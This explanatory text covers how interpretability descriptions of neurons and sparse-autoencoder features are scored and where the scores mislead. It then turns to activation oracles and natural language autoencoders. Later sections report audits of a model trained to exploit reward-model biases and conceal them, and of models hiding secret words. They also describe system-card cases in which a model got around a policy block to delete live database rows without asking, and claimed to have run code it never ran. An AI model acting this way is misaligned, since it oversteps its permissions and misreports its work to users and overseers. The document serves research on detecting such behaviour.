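| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

In many studies, researchers have shown people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asked whether the description fits those inputs. This measures only recall, so for a neuron that responds only to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions by randomly removing half of the correct labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow, or adding extra ones, which imitates one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) and intersection over union, which for "animal" would be 3 pictures out of 6. Correlation failed when they calculated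 it on a mixture of the most strongly activating inputs and a few random ones, which is how researchers usually calculate it for language models.

### Rare features and balanced tests

Suppose a feature fires on 1 passage in 1,000. A scorer using its description catches 95% of the firing passages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On a balanced test, with equal numbers of firing and silent passages, it gets 95% right. On a million ordinary passages, this happens:

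| | Passages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 1,000 | 950 |
| Feature silent | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flagged passages, or about 1.9%, fire the feature. The description is still somewhat useful, since a flagged passage is 19 times as likely as a random one to fire the feature, but it is a poor way to predict when the feature fires.

The same problem arises in medicine. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) warns that balanced accuracy can overstate how useful a diagnostic program is, because even a low rate of false alarms can produce an unmanageable number of them when the disease is rare.

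SAE features can be even rarer than the one in the example. Paulo and colleagues say that each feature fires on less than 0.01% of the relevant text, but they test descriptions on 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it doesn't. If the feature in the example fired on 1 passage in 10,000, only 0.2% of the flags would be correct. Readers also can't tell from the 95% accuracy that Goodfire reported for its neuron descriptions how many false alarms those descriptions would cause in ordinary text.

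For half the flags in the original example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 1,050. A test with 50 silent passages can't measure a rate that low. Even if the scorer made no mistakes on those 50, the true rate could be nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level. The translator needs thousands of silent passages, including near misses.

Whether false alarms matter depends on how a reader uses the description. A reader who looks up a feature after seeing it fire mainly needs good recall, but predicting which prompts will fire a feature for dangerous requests also requires precision.

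### A closer look at GPT-4's descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues showed that a description with a high simulation score can still have serious flaws. They studied 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4-written descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had another language model write sentences containing things that fit the description, and they collected text that activated the neuron.

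The descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. About a third of the inputs that matched a description didn't activate the neuron, and the description missed half of the inputs that did. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within this group, a higher simulation score didn't mean a better description (the correlation was −0.1).

GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. As Huang and colleagues point out, such a small test will rarely reveal false alarms like those the description "stop" produces for the "don't stop" neuron. If 1 passage in 1,000 contains a false alarm, the five random passages have a 0.5% chance of including one.

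Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. If a neuron represents years, researchers can record its activation on "The year after 2000 is" and insert that value while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". The model should then output "2001". They ran tests like this on groups of neurons that GPT-4 had described as being about numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so GPT-4's descriptions had failed to identify the neurons that affected the model's answers.

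These results concern an old model and an early explainer, and descriptions have improved since. The test was also a hard one for single neurons, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing just one neuron changed the answer. The problem with the ten passages persisted because later researchers continued to mix strongly activating passages with random ones.

### Features that fire unreliably

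Sometimes a description fails because of the feature itself. A feature might fire on some harmful requests but not on others that look just like them. The description "harmful requests" would then be wrong, but no short description would be much better.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test a feature's sensitivity without using a description. They give a language model 15 texts that activate the feature and prompt it to write ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

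Tian and colleagues tried this on a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with scores of at least 0.9 on the usual automatic test, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, they asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. The judges called 79% of the texts that had failed to fire the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did fire it.

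Most of the features tested were therefore fairly reliable. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of their sample, because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened. They acknowledge that these exclusions may favour simpler features.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a broad feature such as "maths" doesn't fire on algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature fires instead. Absorption is probably why the "sta" feature didn't fire on "state".

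### Whether scores are repeatable

The average score for a whole dictionary is quite repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard tests five times on one dictionary, with different random choices each time. The average description score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some other measures on artificial activations built from known features, but couldn't check the description score this way because the artificial features have no meaning to describe. The description score also couldn't reliably separate four similar kinds of SAE, because differences between training runs and between stages of training hid any difference between the kinds.

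Two other measures in the benchmark assess SAEs by the effects of switching off chosen features. At some settings, both got worse as the SAEs trained longer, and Chanin recommends against using them. Intervention tests therefore need checking as much as any other test.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that scores for individual features are much less repeatable than averages. They studied roughly 250 features from each of two models, varying the text collection, the sample of passages on which each feature fired, the explainer and the wording of the description. In both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

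Drawing a new sample of firing passages from the same collection produced a nearly new list of the best-described features. For simulation and detection, the top tens from two samples overlapped about as much as chance would predict. A translator who picks out the best-described features after one run is therefore mostly picking features that scored well by chance.

Rewording a description without changing its meaning had little effect on simulation and detection scores but changed fuzzing scores a lot. Yet Paulo and colleagues had found, in a comparison of only 81 descriptions, that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. For now, detection is the safer choice for a single test, though one sample isn't enough for detection either.

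### Scoring without reading the description

A scorer might also get the right answers from clues in the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small. In a typical run, the scorer sees 20 passages that fire the feature and five that don't, and the software marks some words in each. Passages that don't fire the feature have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9, because the software uses a different rule to mark them.

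Chen wrote a simple rule that counts the marks and compares the total with the number that silent passages carry. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without reading any descriptions, while the language models that read them reached 0.838. Another version of the rule works without knowing how many marks silent passages carry, and on 500 new features it scored 0.902 against the language models' 0.844.

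OpenAI's 2023 simulation data has a similar clue. Its files list the five most strongly activating passages for each neuron first. Predicting an activation of 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions had an average correlation of 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so this clue can't have raised its scores.

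The clues don't seem to explain the fuzzing scores either, at least for one scorer. When Chen changed the marks so that counting them no longer helped, a Llama model's accuracy fell by only 0.001. Chen also doesn't find that any published feature ranking is wrong. But a reader can't tell much from a score of 0.84 on a test where counting marks gets 0.97.

A better check is to give the scorer descriptions from other features. Chen did this with passages cut at random points, so that a word's position couldn't help the scorer. Jev, a commercial model, predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given the shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion weights got 0.194 and 0.019. Neither model predicts activations very accurately, but the descriptions clearly help both.

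### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

An accurate description may still reveal nothing about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the randomized networks and had a language model describe the features. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the fuzzing scores for the randomized versions overlapped with those for the trained one.

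A network that has learned nothing can still have features with good descriptions. A random network scrambles the word "kettle" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a direction that picks out "kettle", and the description "the word 'kettle'" is then true. When Heap and colleagues also gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

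The features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, but the fuzzing score didn't reflect this difference. The gap between trained and random networks was also clearer in small models. So the result doesn't mean that SAEs find nothing in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does.

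In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but made parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) random. Descriptions of an ordinary SAE's features scored 0.90 on a test with 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 where it didn't. When the SAE's feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points, the score was 0.88.

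"Close" is a loose term here, because each direction could still turn by up to 37°, which leaves a lot of room for learning. In a stricter version, the part of the SAE that decides when features fire stayed largely random. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7, but that is still a lot for features with mostly random triggers.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran an intervention test, in which they edited features to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but that its people still speak French. The ordinary SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, and the one with fully random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. This test separated learned directions from random ones better than many of the other tests did, but the random ones still did surprisingly well. Korznikov and colleagues say their results are evidence against the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

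Méloux and colleagues compare this kind of result to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity apparently predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

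Useless descriptions can also score well by luck. Suppose a million descriptions are all useless, so the scorer has a 50% chance of being right on each of 100 test passages. About 1,800 of the descriptions will score 65% or more. Correcting for the number of descriptions solves this problem, but it wouldn't remove the good scores that Heap and colleagues found, because those features do respond to particular words.

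For such cases, Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing the result with random networks instead of with chance. A translator could run the whole procedure on the trained network and on 20 randomised copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, or just under 5%. The researchers call this a low bar, but it is easy to apply, and many published scores are reported without it.

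### What a reader should ask for

Before relying on a description, a reader should ask for at least the following:

1. **Precision and recall on new passages.** The test should include near misses, and the precision figure should allow for how rarely the feature fires. A second sample should give similar results.
2. **Newly written text.** Some of it should come from the description, to catch false alarms, and some should imitate passages that fire the feature, to catch features that fire unreliably.
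3. **Scores without the right description.** The translator should repeat the test with another feature's description and with a simple rule that reads no description at all.
4. **A randomised network.** If its features get equally good scores, the description may still be true, but the score is no evidence that the network learned anything.
5. **A prediction about the output.** The translator should write it down before switching the feature off or turning it up, then compare the effect with that of an equally strong change to a random feature.

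More than one description may pass every test. In the kettle example, "things that are about to steam" might fit the same passages as "things that hold hot liquid" and predict the same words. Méloux and colleagues argue that this is the deeper problem, because several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well, and repeating the same tests more carefully can't distinguish between them. New tests sometimes can, but someone has to think of them. Here, passages about a kettle of cold water and a steaming bowl of soup would help.

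Switching a feature off may also change little because other parts of the network can do the same job. And a correct description of one feature doesn't explain how it relates to the others. A reader could know exactly when the kettle feature fires, and that it promotes "boil", without knowing whether it contributed to "stove" scoring higher than "table".

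## Turning a whole activation into free text

Even with a tested description of every feature in a dictionary, a translator gets only a list of labels for the last "the" of the kettle prompt, such as "kitchen equipment" and "a place comes next", each with a strength. The reader has to work out that these together mean "the next word is probably a surface that can hold a kettle". And if the dictionary has no feature for something the model represents, the list can't include it.

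A translator can avoid both problems by giving the activation to a language model and having it write an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one version of this as replacing the learned dictionary with ordinary English. English can combine ideas freely, and nobody has to label thousands of features first. But a language model can write fluently about anything, so the hard part is getting it to describe the activation it was given.

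### Asking a model about an activation

Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no extra training. Researchers record an activation during one run of a model, then insert it while the model processes a different prompt. For example, the second prompt might ask the model to describe a word, with the kettle activation inserted where the word would go. The model then continues the text as usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that models can do this to some extent, but that training them for the task works much better.

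Training requires examples of activations paired with questions about them and correct answers. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt generated such a dataset for *LatentQA* (2026). In one example, a user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. The researchers know this answer is right because it follows from the instruction. After training on many such examples, their model outperformed competing methods at tasks such as uncovering a hidden system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation.

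Karvonen and colleagues developed this approach into activation oracles. An oracle is a copy of the subject model with a small set of additional trained weights. It takes one or more activations and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and outputs a text answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists three kinds of training task: questions about hidden system prompts, yes-or-no questions, and predicting the tokens just before or after the activation. The prediction task is easy to scale up because any text already contains the answers.

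Oracles let people ask new questions without training a new tool for each, but they aren't necessarily more accurate than simpler tools. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) compares them with linear probes, simple classifiers that each detect one property of an activation. Oracles trained on a narrow task usually matched the probes but never clearly beat them. On one test, accuracy rose steeply as the oracle received activations from more token positions. The additional activations make oracles more useful but also give them more of the original text to work from.

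The wording of the question matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. The order of the options can also affect the answer, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and then reverses the options. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can cause blind spots for particular concepts.

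Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer. They can check whether a text is in French, or what the model's system prompt contained. They usually can't check whether the model has already selected a rhyme, so the oracle has to generalise from the questions they can check to the more interesting ones. Someone also has to think of those questions.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

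Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. NLAs score an explanation by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it, so they don't need known answers. Similarly, you could judge a description of a face by how well an artist can draw the face from it. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

The subject model stays unchanged and supplies activations from one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject model.

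The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to explain a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. Software replaces the placeholder's usual vector with the activation, rescaled to a large fixed size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. The verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens, without access to the text that the subject model was processing.

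The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear adjustment converts its activation at the final token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor reads a description of the kettle sentence rather than the sentence itself, so without this adjustment its activation would differ from the subject model's even if the description were perfect.

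Let h be the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ the reconstruction. Training tries to minimise the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this number easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. This gives the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

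Here is a made-up case with two texts and activations of only two numbers. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5).

| Text | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error of guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the kettle prompt | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| a tax form | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.14 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72.

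A perfect score isn't realistic for actual activations. An activation of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 80,000 bits. A 500-token explanation is roughly 375 words, or 3,750 bits at the 10 bits a word used in the earlier counting argument. The explanation therefore has to leave things out, and the FVE measures how much is missing but not what. The missing 28% in the example could be irrelevant detail or the part that determines the next word.

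### Training the pair

If the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the subject model, its first explanations are nonsense, because the subject model has never received a layer's activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and record the subject model's activation at the last token. They then ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of each cut passage that would be most important for a language model's prediction of what comes next.

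One passage, about politics at the Korean court, stops in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Its list includes the need to complete "Joseon", the style of a historical chronicle, and the expectation that an account of a cabinet meeting will follow. The verbalizer learns to produce such a list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This training usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

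Opus 4.5 has no access to the activations, so its lists are educated guesses about what a model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of the lists, short paragraphs with topic headings, also persists through the rest of training.

After the warm start, the two models train together without any written summaries. Each round has three parts:

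1. The verbalizer writes several different explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and software measures the errors.
3. Training makes the explanations with smaller errors more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to the true activation.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because its output is a list of numbers that training can adjust directly. The verbalizer's output is text, which training can't adjust by small amounts, so it learns by trial and error, or reinforcement learning. Suppose it writes two explanations for the kettle prompt, "household scene, next word a surface" and "instructions from a recipe", and the reconstruction errors are 0.1 and 0.3. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the first and less likely to write ones like the second.

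The loss doesn't require the explanations to be readable or true. To make them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start and a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from changing its writing too much. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors (576 processor-hours). A frontier model would require much more compute.

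Explanations generally became more informative as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from context, and scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%, so the warm start had already taught it most of what it needed for that task. The explanations also became steadily less well written during training.

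### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

The earlier couplet example, in which an explanation mentioned "rabbit" before the model wrote it, comes from Claude Opus 4.6. The first line ended with "grab it", and the explanation came from the line break that followed. To test whether this information affected the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor.

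The difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, is a vector that points from the rabbit explanation towards the mouse one. They added it to the residual stream at the line break:

h(new) = h(old) + α × ‖h(old)‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

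The choice of layer may be part of the reason. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, but for that model they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

Because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the added vector might have made that word more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more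 often than with a random vector.

This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used, since the edit didn't supply the answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Finding the causes of two odd behaviours

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian after "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned that language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

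This pattern led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. Perhaps someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, which would teach the model to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. The case is persuasive because the explanations led to a hypothesis that they could check without the NLA.

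In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

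Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly SAE features influence an output. The graph contained an "ends in 91" feature from the model's own calculation and an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result, and the first influenced the answer more. The NLA produced the hypothesis quickly, but the evidence about how the model chose between the two numbers came from the features.

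### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help in a full investigation, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Those researchers had given it documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of them and to hide this. An AI agent acting as auditor had to discover that the model's odd habits were all attempts to exploit known flaws in reward models.

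Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help, with or without the training data. They revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA's explanations sometimes described the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias, and a few named the Oxford study.

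The comparison isn't quite even, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model. Both tools were trained on ordinary text that didn't include the invented study, but the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of it. The verbalizer might have decoded the connection from the activation, or the activation might have contained only "chocolate" and the rest might have come from the verbalizer's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge already in the model. The result is still useful to auditors, who could also start from a copy of the real model they are investigating, but it is weaker evidence that the activation itself contained the motive.

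The choice of layer also made a large difference. The output of an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, but the output for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits, so an auditor who tried only the later layer would have missed the motive. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that auditors found. It also gave no benefit when auditors could search the collection that contained the invented study, because a search for "reward model" found the study almost immediately. Even in the favourable condition, at least 85% of the audits failed.

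### Explaining the difference between two models

An auditor often wants to know what fine-tuning changed. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to find out by running the same text through the original model and the fine-tuned one, subtracting one activation from the other, and giving the difference to the verbalizer:

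Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

A verbalizer trains only on whole activations, so it might not produce anything sensible from a difference between activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested this with word analogies. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", to see whether the explanation would mention "queen". When the activations came from the words themselves, the explanations named the right word 80% to 87% of the time, across about 30,000 such combinations and four open models. They hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word. Some answers are easy to guess from one of the words, as with Iraq and Baghdad, but the success rate was still 77% to 82% in cases where explanations of the added word's activation alone never mentioned the answer.

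They then studied copies of the models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, with 20 words for each model. The explanations of the differences revealed the secret word for most of the copies. The word was usually easiest to find at tokens that came before the user's prompt, such as the markers that open a turn. A model processes these tokens before the prompt, so their activations are the same whatever the user asks. The auditor doesn't have to think of a revealing question or have the fine-tuned model generate any text.

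Some of these successes were luck, because the NLAs tended to mention "book" and "song" for every copy, including those with other secrets. Comparing several fine-tuned models reveals this kind of false success, just as swapping descriptions between features reveals it in feature labels.

Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma-3-12B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used six of the 20 secret words for this training and added a bonus to the reward when an explanation contained the secret word. On seven words kept for the final test, the share of explanations that mentioned the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

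NLAs did less well at identifying broad changes in behaviour. In another test, the fine-tuned models had learned to give one kind of bad advice, and an AI agent used each method's output to try to work out what had changed. The table shows the agent's average grades, from 1 to 5. The activation difference lens combines several older methods, including Patchscopes and steering. The last column is for an agent that could only question the two models.

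| Type of advice | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The style of the NLA's explanations seems partly responsible. They usually begin with the genre and format of the text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mention finance only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated format labels for the main finding. The explanations probably begin this way because the warm-start prompt asked for such features.

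An NLA can usually be reused on a lightly fine-tuned copy of its model, which avoids training another. For Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma models, the FVE on copies with secret words stayed about the same or rose slightly. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts about the secret. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a version with extensive further training on code. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring how far the activations have moved before relying on an existing NLA.

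### Use in later audits

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs when testing new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes an investigator based on Claude that reads transcripts flagged as concerning and compares the NLA's explanations with what the model said. In some cases, the model stopped work early, and the explanations mentioned fatigue or a shrinking token budget, neither of which the model had given as a reason. According to the card, Anthropic doesn't treat such explanations as reliable accounts of the model's internal thoughts.

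In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a case where a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows from a live database. The model considered a workaround, then used it without asking. Just before that, the explanations indicated that the user had approved the deletion, but the transcript contains no such approval. If the explanations were right, the model had mistaken an assumption for permission, which needs a different remedy than knowingly ignoring a rule.

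Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a coding session in which the model could not run code but told the user that one version of a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The transcript alone proves this was false. According to the explanations of the model's activations, it "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing the experiment, which suggests it represented the claim as false while making it.

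These examples come from early snapshots of the two later models and from transcripts chosen because something already looked wrong. They show what an investigator can find, but not how often the explanations are right.

### When to choose free text

Free text is most useful when a translator has no hypothesis yet. Before the language-switching investigation, nobody had a reason to ask an oracle whether Opus 4.6 represented an English-speaking user as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to a leading question, because the question itself suggests a plausible answer. Once the translator has a specific question, an oracle may be more convenient. Further training can turn a verbalizer into an oracle, but starting from a model that has learned to predict nearby tokens takes less compute and often works about as well.

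An explanation is also short enough to read, at a few hundred words. Describing every neuron that a large model needs for one token would take millions. But those descriptions cover computation throughout the network, while the explanation covers one layer's activation at one moment. It doesn't show which earlier tokens produced that activation or what later layers do with it.

A reader also can't tell which part of the activation led to a particular claim. A feature's strength comes from a simple calculation that anyone can repeat, but a verbalizer is a whole language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. For the same reason, it might pick up information that an SAE or a linear probe could miss because the information isn't stored along a single direction.

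The compute an NLA needs limits how widely a translator can use it. At 500 tokens per activation, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces 5 million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. An SAE or a probe needs far less compute, so the translator can use one to scan many conversations and then run the NLA only on the passages that the scan picks out.

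For the kettle prompt, a translator might run an NLA at the last "the" and read that the next word is somewhere to heat water. That would suggest why "stove" scored higher than "table". The translator would still have to test this explanation by switching off the neurons or features that represent heating.

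## Checking that the text reports the activation

An FVE of 0.7 doesn't show that an NLA's explanations are true, because calculating the FVE never involves checking a sentence against the model.

### A false explanation with a good score

Šekrst and Geld developed this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026). They divide an explanation into a part that identifies the activation and a part that describes what the activation does. In their example, the explanation is that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score.

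The kettle prompt, whose activation was (1, 0) in the earlier two-number example, can show how this works. The numbers are again invented.

| Explanation | True? | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| household scene | yes | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 |
| household scene; the model is looking for somewhere to heat water | yes | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 |
| household scene; the model is working out who owns the kettle | no | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 |
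| household scene; the model is recalling a soup recipe | partly | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 |

The last explanation gets the best score because the word "soup" happens to move the reconstruction toward the original activation. Training would therefore make the verbalizer more likely to produce that explanation, even though the model isn't recalling a recipe.

A label can even be wrong every time without lowering the FVE. If the verbalizer writes "boats" for every activation about kettles and for nothing else, the reconstructor can learn to turn "boats" into the kettle activation, because it trains on the verbalizer's explanations.

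Changing the model's activations is a better test of what they do. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed a feature labeled "Texas" and put in one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the "Texas" label had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

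Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could at least help separate true claims from false ones. They deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld reply that a real test of truth would treat all false claims alike. One would expect the observed order if claims closer to the activation help the reconstruction more, since true claims about a text are usually the closest.

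The trends were also too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true, and the deleted claims were all about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. So the reconstruction score can't establish that a claim is true. Finding out how often the claims are false requires checking the claims themselves.

### Invented details

Claims about the input are the easiest to check, because the input is available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge the checkable claims. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about details, such as supposed quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For example, an explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention.

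Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. But a verbalizer can repeat false claims too. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle was asked to predict Qwen 3 32B's answers to arithmetic problems from the model's activations. The numbers 10 and 12 appeared in its predictions for every problem, including those whose answers were 138 and −8369. A translator can catch this kind of mistake by checking whether the same claim appears for unrelated texts.

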